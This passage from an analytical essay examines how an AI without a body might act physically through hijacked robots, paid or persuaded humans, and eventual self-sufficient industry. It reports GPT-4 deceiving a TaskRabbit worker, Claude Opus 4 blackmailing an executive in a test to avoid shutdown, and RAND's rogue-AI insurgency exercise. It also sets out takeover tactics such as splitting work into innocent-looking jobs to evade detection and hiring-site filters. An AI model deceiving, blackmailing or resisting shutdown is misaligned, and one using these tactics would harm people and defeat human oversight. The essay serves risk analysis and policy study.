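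How much harm a robot can do also depends on its abilities. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm whoever controls it, while a humanoid capable of general housework can do many kinds of damage. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. An onboard computer makes a hijacked robot harder to stop because its software can keep running after its network connection is cut.

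The paper's remedies start with giving a robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires. A robot could, for example, accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station and ignore wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller. The researchers also suggest banning AGI from creating robot control software without direct human authorisation and supervision. If regulators applied such a rule to systems short of AGI, it might already affect laboratories where Nvidia's coding agents rewrite the code that trains robots.

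Vermeer and colleagues concede that nearly all, and perhaps all, comprehensive limits on robots' abilities would put economic competitiveness at risk. The features that make a robot worth buying also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. Inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of machines, and a company could follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. The researchers also worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers, who accounted for more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

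The "millions" in RAND's warning include drones, autonomous vehicles and mobile robots of many kinds, most of which could do only a few things for a hijacker. The machines with arms and legs number in the tens of thousands, and their hands still fail at many ordinary jobs. The market research company IDC (2026) expects humanoid shipments to exceed 510,000 by 2030. RAND's paper is therefore more convincing as advice on designing future robots than as a description of the danger in 2026. Vermeer and colleagues present it mainly as such advice, arguing that designs and standards are easier to change now than they will be later.

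### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

RAND has also tested how the American government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise that began in the spring of 2025. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. According to the report, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

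In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the government learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

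The participants had trouble with the first half because the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They did not think the country could do both. An AI could benefit from this confusion without planning it, because governments would suspect each other first.

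In every run, participants wanted to shut down the machines the attacker might control, but they doubted the government could do this well. The government did not know which systems were at risk, it would need the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad, and a shutdown command might not work on a machine already under hostile control. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots. Others even considered electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Munroe had also mentioned as a possible advantage for humans. Participants disagreed about whether the public should help by smashing robots, since people might destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

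The exercise is not evidence that such an attack is possible, because the organisers wrote its success into the scenario and did not ask participants to find a technical flaw in it. It is better evidence about preparation, although any government would look unready in a two-hour exercise with no advance briefing. If a government had no list of the machines or no off switch, however, a week of study would not fix that.

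Waymo's freeway pause is a partial real-life comparison. California imposed its ban five days after the incident with the highway patrol. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides that same day in all five markets where it offered them. One regulator and one cooperative company could restrict thousands of machines quickly, but the company still controlled its cars. In a hijacking, the attacker might control the channel used to tell them to stop.

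### How long a stolen fleet would last

Once an attack was obvious, owners would stop charging and maintaining their machines, and battery life would be the first limit on how long most could keep going. An electric car with a range of 250 miles could drive for a little over eight hours at Munroe's 30 miles an hour. Most humanoids would stop within a few hours, and most small drones much sooner. A factory arm could work for as long as it had mains power, but anyone who could reach the right switch could cut that power.

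Recharging would be difficult without human help. A robotaxi can drive itself to a depot, but a person usually has to plug it in. A hijacked humanoid might manage that, because a car's charging plug is large and its socket is in a known place, unlike the small connectors that robots fail to handle in laboratory trials. The owners could still lock the depot or turn off the chargers.

An attacker would also have to choose its targets carefully. In RAND's scenario, the machines use vehicles and also attack water and power systems. But an AI that brought down the grid would leave its own fleet with nowhere to charge. The power cut in San Francisco suggests that some robotaxis might stop even before their batteries ran out.

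Even robots with electricity would need repairs. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told Global Times that designing a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are entirely separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Someone who hijacked the robots would not automatically get the company's mechanics or spare parts. More robots would break down over weeks and months, though a surprise attack might be over long before then.

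Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work on infrastructure, there might be too few trained people to restore it. That could leave neither side good at repairs, although only people could make new parts without first learning how.

All these deadlines start when the owners notice the hijacking. Until then, a hijacker could leave the robots at their ordinary jobs, and the owners' staff would unknowingly help the hijacker by charging the robots, replacing their worn motors and ordering spare parts.

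## People as an AI's hands

A depot worker who plugs in a robotaxi without knowing that an AI has hijacked it is doing physical work for the AI. The main reply to the argument about bodies, based on cases like this, is that an AI doesn't need hands as long as people will act for it.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a well-known version of this reply in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside why AI systems might attack people and asks whether they could win, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that each AI is no cleverer than a skilled human and can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, so the AIs' advantage is in their numbers.

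Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky supposes that the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run. The amount of computation used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and use it to rent chips for more copies.

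Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. He says people on Earth ought to worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and that they ought to worry about AIs without bodies for the same reason.

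The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks an internet connection is harmless, but it is weaker in one respect. Nobody on Earth could switch off another planet, whereas AIs run on servers in buildings that people can enter. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and suggests they could get around it partly by using people again. Human allies could rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which would officially belong to the allies, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. The AIs' success would therefore depend heavily on how they get people to do things, which his essay covers only briefly.

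### A shop with an AI manager

The most open way for an AI to get people to do physical work for it is to employ them. An employer needs money, legal standing and some means of supervising staff. Andon Labs, the company behind Claude's vending machine, tested all three in the spring of 2026 when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit.

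Luna easily found people to hire. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it advertised on the jobs site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of five to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. When one applicant said they couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. It hired two full-time workers, Fortune reports, and also commissioned a mural and arranged for rubbish collection and a security system. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna mistakenly tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries.

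Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the signing legally required a human notary. Andon Labs took out the lease and formally employs the staff. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company doesn't want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. An AI without such a sponsor would need to find a person or company to act as the formal employer.

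Luna did worst at supervising staff. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it for months. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), citing logs that TIME examined, reports that an Andon Labs staff member had to prompt Luna to look for the rules. Luna then recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the staff member asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", which Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admits was a leading question. People at the company carried out the dismissal.

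The shop's balance fell to $61,186 in five months. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight more months, after which Luna would need a subsidy to keep its staff. More generally, an AI that pays people to do its physical work loses them when it runs out of money.

Staff can make up for some of an AI's ignorance about the physical world. Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A robot arm with the same instructions might have put the eggs in the oven.

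### Hiring by the job

An AI that can't employ people can pay them through an intermediary. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where AI agents hire humans. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and price, post a job, and leave the payment with the site until someone has finished the work.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them through channels designed for software, although people can use those channels too. The median pay was $25. In one listing, an account called Clawdia wanted somebody to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another listing, which included the line "I need a body," offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, including screw positions and camera holes, and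 attracted 31 applications. Either a person or an AI could have written it, but an AI with $90 could evidently find people willing to help with the first stage of making a body, although a shell design is still far from a working robot.

The site claimed 539,000 registrations within two weeks, and the median listing had 29 applicants. But Mehta and Deshkumar's counts imply that requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places they advertised. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The site's first weeks therefore gave stronger evidence that people would apply to work for an AI than that AIs were getting much work done.

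Only 14 of the February listings required the worker to be at a particular place. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that physical work was much more common on 31 May, when 48.5% of 779 listings, nearly all from the same site, asked for some action in the physical world. The two studies define physical work differently, which may explain some of the increase. Requesters had also already cancelled more than half of the May listings.

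Of the 72 listings labeled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% were requests for physical action, compared with 45% of those labeled as coming from a human. That fits the idea that AIs hire people mainly for tasks the AIs can't do themselves. However, the 72 listings came from only 20 account names, and the labels are unverified, so they don't prove that any AI was hiring people on its own initiative.

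An absent employer also has to check that the work is done. In YeckehZaare's sample, employers asked for photographs in 37% of listings and for video in 27%. Photographs may be enough for a delivery, but they show little about whether a weld is sound or a worker has tightened a bolt properly, and a dishonest worker can fake them.

RentAHuman's own plans would also help improve robots. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company mentions recording household chores for robot training and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Robot developers lack this kind of recording, so an AI could hire people to produce the data needed to train better robots.

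Laboratories offer more specialised help. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote the code for the machines that mixed the ingredients. People carried the sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions. Commercial "cloud laboratories" run experiments for customers who never visit. To use one, an AI needs an account, money and an order that passes the laboratory's checks. These services are the most worrying form of hired help for anyone who shares Noah Smith's fear of AI-designed viruses, because a few small orders could do more harm than a large number of couriers.

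### Persuading, lying and threatening

An AI doesn't need to pay people if it can persuade them to help. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because they cost the giver money. But donating takes a minute, and few people would try to talk the giver out of it. Persuading someone to spend six months fitting out an unexplained building is much harder, since their family and colleagues would have months to ask questions.

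An AI can use deception to make a strange request seem ordinary. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center had it seek help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, who asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

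This famous episode shows less than people often suppose. A researcher prompted GPT-4 and operated the website for it, and the worker did nothing physical. The job lasted a few minutes and needed only one lie. A longer project would require the AI to keep many lies consistent, which could be difficult given that Luna couldn't keep track of its own attendance policy.

Threats require some hold over the victim, such as a secret. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, and because the executive was fictional, the experiment didn't test whether a real person would give in. The blackmail was also meant only to prevent a shutdown, which is easier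 to extort than months of skilled work. A blackmailed engineer would have good reason to work badly or go to the police.

### Willing allies

Karnofsky also considers people who knowingly help an AI because it offers them money or promises to treat them well when AIs are in charge. One such ally may be more useful than a hundred hired strangers. The ally knows the purpose of the work and can sign a lease, meet an inspector and assemble parts that other people made separately.

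An AI and its human ally would have difficulty trusting each other. No court would enforce the AI's promise to treat the ally well after a takeover, so the ally has to believe both that the AI will win and that it will keep its word. The AI has to reveal enough of its plan that the ally could betray it, and someone who helps for money might accept a better offer from the other side.

Andon Labs is a harmless example of how much a willing partner can provide. To learn how AI managers behave, it gave Luna money, took out the lease, put the workers on its payroll and dismissed one of them on Luna's recommendation. When a legitimate organisation does this, all the other methods of getting help become easier. An AI might find such an organisation without deceiving anyone, since a company that expects to profit from an AI's work already has a reason to supply it with staff.

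### A voice in the ear

An AI that has people working for it could also try to make them more skilled. In *AI-directed human labour*, people do physical work while an AI system instructs them step by step. A worker wears a camera and an earpiece, and the AI identifies the parts in view, describes the next step and checks the result before moving on. It could direct many people at once and change one person's instructions when another falls behind.

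Using a person as the AI's hands avoids two of the problems that make robots bad mechanics. Language models are too slow to control a robot's joints, but they are fast enough to tell a person which screw to loosen. The person also has a sense of touch and can report that a bolt feels ready to snap. With good instructions, somebody who had never opened a robot could probably replace its elbow motor, a job that almost no robot hand could do because of the loose wires.

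Instruction helps most when the hard part is knowing what to do, as it often is when looking for a fault, and less when the task takes manual skill. A beginner who is told exactly how to weld a joint will still weld it badly, because holding the torch steady takes practice. Instructions also depend on the AI having an accurate picture of the workplace, which Mona lacked when it ordered the eggs.

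In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss an AI civilisation that depends on unskilled people with cameras on their heads. Lee thinks it would need far more of them than the thousand Cotra suggests, but he agrees the arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts people would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't.

Lee may be too optimistic about that. According to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, Felix Carson, who works at Andon Market, said of having an AI boss, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." Luna is a lenient manager and doesn't dictate each movement, so Carson's job is much more pleasant than the one Lee has in mind. Still, people accept unpleasant jobs for money, and a human employer could introduce the earpieces long before an AI was in charge of anything.

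### Two times three times two

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how much more an economy could produce if AI directed its manual workers. They describe it as a rough research note, and they reach the estimate by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average |
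| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People leave desk jobs that AI can do |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They also allow for AI helping people to outperform the best workers of today.

The first two factors probably overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they attract good workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Top firms may also have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Advice also can't make a slow worker as strong or deft as a fast one.

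The third factor holds only if former office workers are as good at manual work as the people already doing it, and there are enough tools for everyone. In a common economic approximation, output is proportional to *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the stock of buildings and machines and *L* is the effective amount of labour. If *K* stays the same, doubling *L* multiplies output by only about 1.6. Applying this to the first and third factors reduces the total from 12 to about 7.6. If half of the gain attributed to better organisation comes from equipment, location and the like, the second factor falls from 3 to 2 and the total falls to about 5.

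A fivefold gain would still be enormous, but it would happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently and further growth would need more machines. These figures all assume that businesses cooperate openly. An AI that had to hide its purpose couldn't reorganise a factory or explain to the workers what they were making, so its gain would probably be much smaller.

### Hawking's cat

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence can make up for a lack of physical means. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking could study the cat's psychology for years, but if it didn't want to go in, he couldn't make it. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would be similarly helpless and would have to talk to people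 to achieve its goals. He adds that even Einstein, who could use his arms, might fail to get an unwilling cat into a carrier.

Cegłowski's example of Hawking and his cat shows that understanding a cat isn't enough to move it, but Hawking could ask someone else to lift the cat, and people will often do that for a wage or as a favour. He had carers and assistants, and with their help he travelled the world. Cegłowski's point has more force when the AI needs the consent of a person who is unwilling to give it. For example, a local official might insist on meeting a factory's chief executive before granting a permit, and the AI can't hire a different official.

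Hired people are also less dependable than machines. They can refuse, as most of the farms that Farmer Fred approached did, and they talk about their work. The café staff in Stockholm put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. They knew the orders came from an AI and found them funny, but employees who thought somebody was secretly ordering parts for a weapon could be just as talkative. Once the authorities knew, they could freeze a bank account or order people to stop work. Most employees would obey a court order, which would have no effect on a robot under hostile control.

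### Jobs that look innocent

The usual answer to these objections is that an AI could divide its plan into jobs that look harmless on their own. If each of *n* workers independently has a probability *q* of becoming suspicious and alerting someone who stops the project, the chance that no worker does so is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Number of workers | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
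| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured *q*. But they show how Timothy Lee can be right that an AI could not secretly build an army, even though a small project might well go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, dividing one suspicious job among ten people makes the plan safer for the AI only if each of them becomes less than a tenth as likely to report it.

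RentAHuman's workers already see a task's description but not the aim behind it, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out. The site's data described the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came through channels for software. Seven listings asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to an address where software would collect them. Asking a library for information is harmless, but an AI could use the same method to learn who is on duty at a laboratory, and each caller would think it was an ordinary survey.

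Dividing the work also creates problems for the AI. If the goal is to build a device, someone eventually has to assemble the parts, and that person sees all of them. Workers who don't know what a part is for can't warn that it won't fit, whereas Mona's staff could object to the eggs because they knew the café had no stove. An AI that hides the purpose of the work therefore has to plan the physical details correctly by itself, which neither Luna nor Mona could do reliably. Better models should make fewer planning mistakes, so this protection will probably weaken.

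A hiring site has more information than any one worker. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abuse, based on signs such as requests to create accounts in bulk, and applied them to the February listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one was a false alarm. This result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the same listings. They also warn that a sophisticated requester could evade the rules by changing the wording or dividing a large job into smaller ones.

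*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore argues that filters on such sites must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. A site could do that by comparing all the jobs from one account, or from accounts that send their results to the same address. Spotting a harmful combination would be much harder if an AI ordered the parts from one company, hired a courier through a second and found someone to assemble them through a third, because none of the three would have a record of every step.

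## Running a whole industry without people

An AI that hires people to do its physical work depends on them, even if it hides what the work is for. To do without them, it would need machines for every job from mining to running data centres. An AI with those machines would be self-sufficient as Ajeya Cotra defined the term in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her definition requires that the AIs and the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them be able to keep producing more copies indefinitely.

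Survival alone would not meet this definition. A data centre that ran on hydroelectric power for five years and then wore out would fail it, as would robots that repaired themselves from a warehouse of spare parts until the parts were used up. Cotra thinks the AIs might at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more chips, buildings and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

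Whether AI is self-sufficient also depends on where people have put it to work. Suppose AI systems could operate robots well enough to build and maintain power stations, but people still did those jobs themselves. If everyone then died, the AIs would have the skill but too few robots in the right places, and the grid might fail before they could make more. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a strength of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

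A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the automation of any industry into three stages. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could first produce anything without people. No major industry has reached this stage; combine harvesters, for example, would stand idle without people. At *parity*, losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, just as a chess computer now plays better without a human partner.

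Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in producing AI, because the machines have to make chips faster than existing chips fail. At the 2–5% monthly failure rate in IBM's AI clusters, they would have to repair or replace 24–60% of their stock each year just to keep it from shrinking. Cotra warns that AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its work to machines that could barely do it.

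### A million people or a thousand

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy. These differ in how many people the AIs would still need, such as a million, 10,000 or 1,000, and in whether those people would have to be specialists or could follow instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. She would like someone to map the whole system and track the number over time.

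Cotra's version with a thousand people also includes millions of robots. The people would do odd jobs, like the worker in an almost fully automated factory who moves things from one place to another. In their debate, Timothy Lee objects that these jobs are scattered across the world. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile.

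Scattering the remaining work across many sites would raise the number of people needed to do it. As a rough example, if AI needed 30 million workers and machines took over 99% of their hours, enough work would remain for 300,000 people. But keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours. If the remaining work were spread over 200,000 sites that each needed someone on call, it would take a million people, most of whom would spend their shifts waiting. Automating more of the work at a site would not reduce its staff until no task there needed a person.

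Globaia, which maps the physical supply chain behind AI, lists 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. Keeping one person on duty at each site at all times would take about 2,000 people, but the whole industry would need more, because the map covers only critical stages and the sites buy from many other places. An AI could reduce the number of people needed by moving them between sites, building up stocks or running a simpler economy without goods it has no use for, such as coffee or shoes.

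### Freight and packaging

A new AI chip typically reaches its data centre by aircraft and lorry. Driverless lorries operate on a few routes, but people still fly the planes, drive most of the lorries and do much of the loading.

Before the chip ships, machines package it by mounting the processor and stacks of memory on a shared base so that they work as one component. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, describes an automated packaging plant where one rail system carries four kinds of container and software routes each one. Its description covers what the machines do, so it provides little evidence about how much work is left for people.

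### Inside a chip factory

A chip factory, or *fab*, turns blank discs of silicon called wafers into chips. Machines repeatedly deposit thin films on each wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted material. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of one input can stop production.

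Much of the routine processing in a semiconductor fab needs no human decisions. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, by an engineer at an older fab, follows a batch of 25 wafers. Software finds a free furnace, checks its condition and settings, and selects the recipe. If a film then measures too thick, a good system repeats the measurement automatically, which takes about two hours. In a less automated fab, a person has to repeat it, and the batch waits four hours. Software also adjusts later steps based on the results of earlier ones, and can send three wafers ahead of the rest as a test.

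At TSMC's Arizona site, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). The site also has about 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff, partly because people still maintain the machines. SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics*, the summary of a talk by the equipment maker Lam Research, reports that nobody has had to work at the front of the machines since overhead transport arrived in the early 2000s. Maintenance happens behind the machines, where there has been little or no automation.

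TSMC's chief information officer has listed cleanroom jobs that robots could take on, including replacing machine parts, precision cleaning and refilling supplies (UDN's *台積電運用 AI 策略解密 資訊長提下世代機器人應用2關鍵* (2026)). The maintenance notes in *Semiconductor Fabs III* show that in such work, as in other repairs, the plan can change once the machine is open. In one example, a technician investigating a faulty lift removes five parts and finds one sticking. The technician replaces that part and two others of the same type, since the machine is already open, and puts the remaining two back.

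People in modern fabs also move materials between floors and unpack deliveries, and workers in older fabs push wafer containers on carts (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). These jobs look easier to automate. By January 2022, TSMC had installed machines to pack and unpack wafers at its main Taiwanese fabs, saving about 13 million manual tasks a year (TSMC, *An Innovation Pioneer*, 2022). STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoids in its factories over the next few years, partly to load wafers in old fabs (Tom's Hardware, *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*). Newer fabs already use simpler machines for that job.

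Maintenance will probably take longer to automate. In the summer of 2025, the industry association SEMI surveyed 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automated preventive maintenance to take another 8.23 years, until late 2033, and about half expected it to take ten years (Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*). But Samsung and SK hynix both plan to have an autonomous fab by 2030. The two timetables are compatible if an "autonomous" fab can still have a maintenance crew.

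SEMI attributes the delay to a lack of common standards and says technology is not the obstacle. Shim explains in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that machines are not designed for robots to work on, and neither are the logistics for more than 97% of components. SEMI develops standards, so it has a reason to see the problem this way, and robots' difficulty with connectors in laboratory trials suggests that technology is also part of the problem. But standard parts and fittings would help with those difficulties.

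Companies have only begun to use robots for maintenance. Lam Research launched a robot in 2024 that installs, fastens and cleans consumable parts. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots in September 2026 and is still working out their routes and how to store parts for them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). Inspection is further along. At GlobalFoundries in Singapore, two four-legged Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections since April, and 99% of their missions have succeeded. The company will start testing the humanoid Atlas in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs it can do (The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026)).

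In *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), the same engineer proposes testing a fab's automation by removing all the people and timing how long it takes to stop. No company has a commercial reason to try this, but it is possible to estimate how hard the test would be. A fab takes 1–1.5 days to process each patterned layer, so a chip with 80 layers takes about three or four months. If each of 1,000 steps had a one-in-1,000 chance of needing a person, 37% of batches would finish. If the chance were one in 100, almost none would. Later batches would do worse because no one would be there to repair broken machines.

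### The machines, wafers and buildings behind the fab

The finest patterns on a chip require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and specialists spend months installing it at the customer's fab. ASML ships only dozens a year, so a robot built for one step of their assembly would get little use. This is a reason to doubt that the profit motive will automate the whole chain, since specialised robots pay for themselves by repeating a task many times, and some of the most important machines are made in very small numbers.

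In the debate, interviewer Clara Collier raised a similar doubt about suppliers further up the chain, which may have less incentive to automate. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do that work. A robot that could learn any assembly job would be useful even if ASML did not sell thousands of machines.

Automation also creates supply problems. Factory equipment commonly uses motors with rare-earth magnets, whose export China restricts. TSMC has asked suppliers about motors without these magnets, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026). A fab that replaced its technicians with robots would need more motors, and therefore more mining and refining to make them.

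Fabs get blank wafers from specialist suppliers. A furnace melts purified silicon in a quartz crucible, and a machine dips a seed crystal into the liquid and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. Other machines slice it into wafers and polish them. Computers control much of the process, but people still service the furnaces and replace the crucibles.

In Cotra's outline of the chain, robots mine high-purity quartz and make wafers from it. Most of the silicon actually comes from more ordinary quartz, while the purest natural quartz goes into the crucibles used to melt the silicon. Much of this purest quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped production in September 2024. People had to repair the damage before production could resume. Driverless trucks already work in some large mines, but a mine without people would also need robots that could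 clear up after a flood.

Power stations need few people from hour to hour, and operators run many solar and hydroelectric plants remotely. Overhauling a turbine or building a new plant still takes a crew. Building a fab takes far more people. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* reports that a single site takes about 6,000 construction workers and nine million metres of cable. That workforce is twice the staff of TSMC's Arizona site. TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, and its senior vice-president Cliff Hou named a severe shortage of construction workers as the biggest obstacle to expansion (SBS News' *TSMC "AI 수요 폭발로 전세계 20개 팹 건설…그래도 부족* (2026)). An AI that only kept existing fabs running could do without most of these workers for a while, but a self-sufficient one could not, because it would have to grow.

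### Machines that copy themselves

A self-copying industrial system's *closure* is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself. A system with 100% closure needs only raw materials and a natural energy source such as sunlight.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by plenty of loose parts. It contains a builder that can assemble anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in the right order. It also carries a description of itself. The builder uses this description to assemble a second machine, and the copier then copies the description for the new machine to carry.

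If a machine's description had to include a complete description of itself, that second description would need a third inside it, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy without interpreting. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann also designed a self-copying pattern on a mathematical grid. Arthur Burks completed the design and published it after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

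This work showed that a machine can copy itself without contradiction. However, the imagined machine makes none of its components, so its closure is low. The work solves the problem of assembly but leaves out mining, refining and manufacturing.

A 1980 NASA summer study tried to fill that gap with a design. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, describes a factory that would begin as a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Its robots would use solar power to dig up lunar soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble a second factory. The designers thought it could produce 90–96% of what it needed. The rest would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Nobody has built the factory, so the percentages are design estimates.

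Even a small gap in closure stops the copying once the stockpile of imported parts runs out. If a factory has mass *M* and closure *c* by mass, each copy needs (1 − *c*)*M* of imported parts, so a stockpile of mass *S* is enough for *S* / [(1 − *c*)*M*] copies. With 40 tonnes in store, a 100-tonne factory could make four copies of itself at 90% closure and ten at 96%. Measuring closure by mass understates the remaining problem, because the missing chips might weigh only a few kilograms, but producing them would take a fab and its entire supply chain.

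In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated "robot metabolism" on a small scale, showing that robots can grow and improve by taking in parts from their surroundings. They built bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. The modules formed flat shapes and then folded into three-dimensional robots. One tetrahedral robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could not make the bars, though, or the motors, batteries, electronics and magnets inside them.

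If everyone died, the surviving machines would have something like von Neumann's supply of loose components, because the world is full of cars, phones and stocked warehouses. Salvage could postpone the need for full closure, perhaps for years, although the newest AI chips would be hard to salvage except from other data centres.

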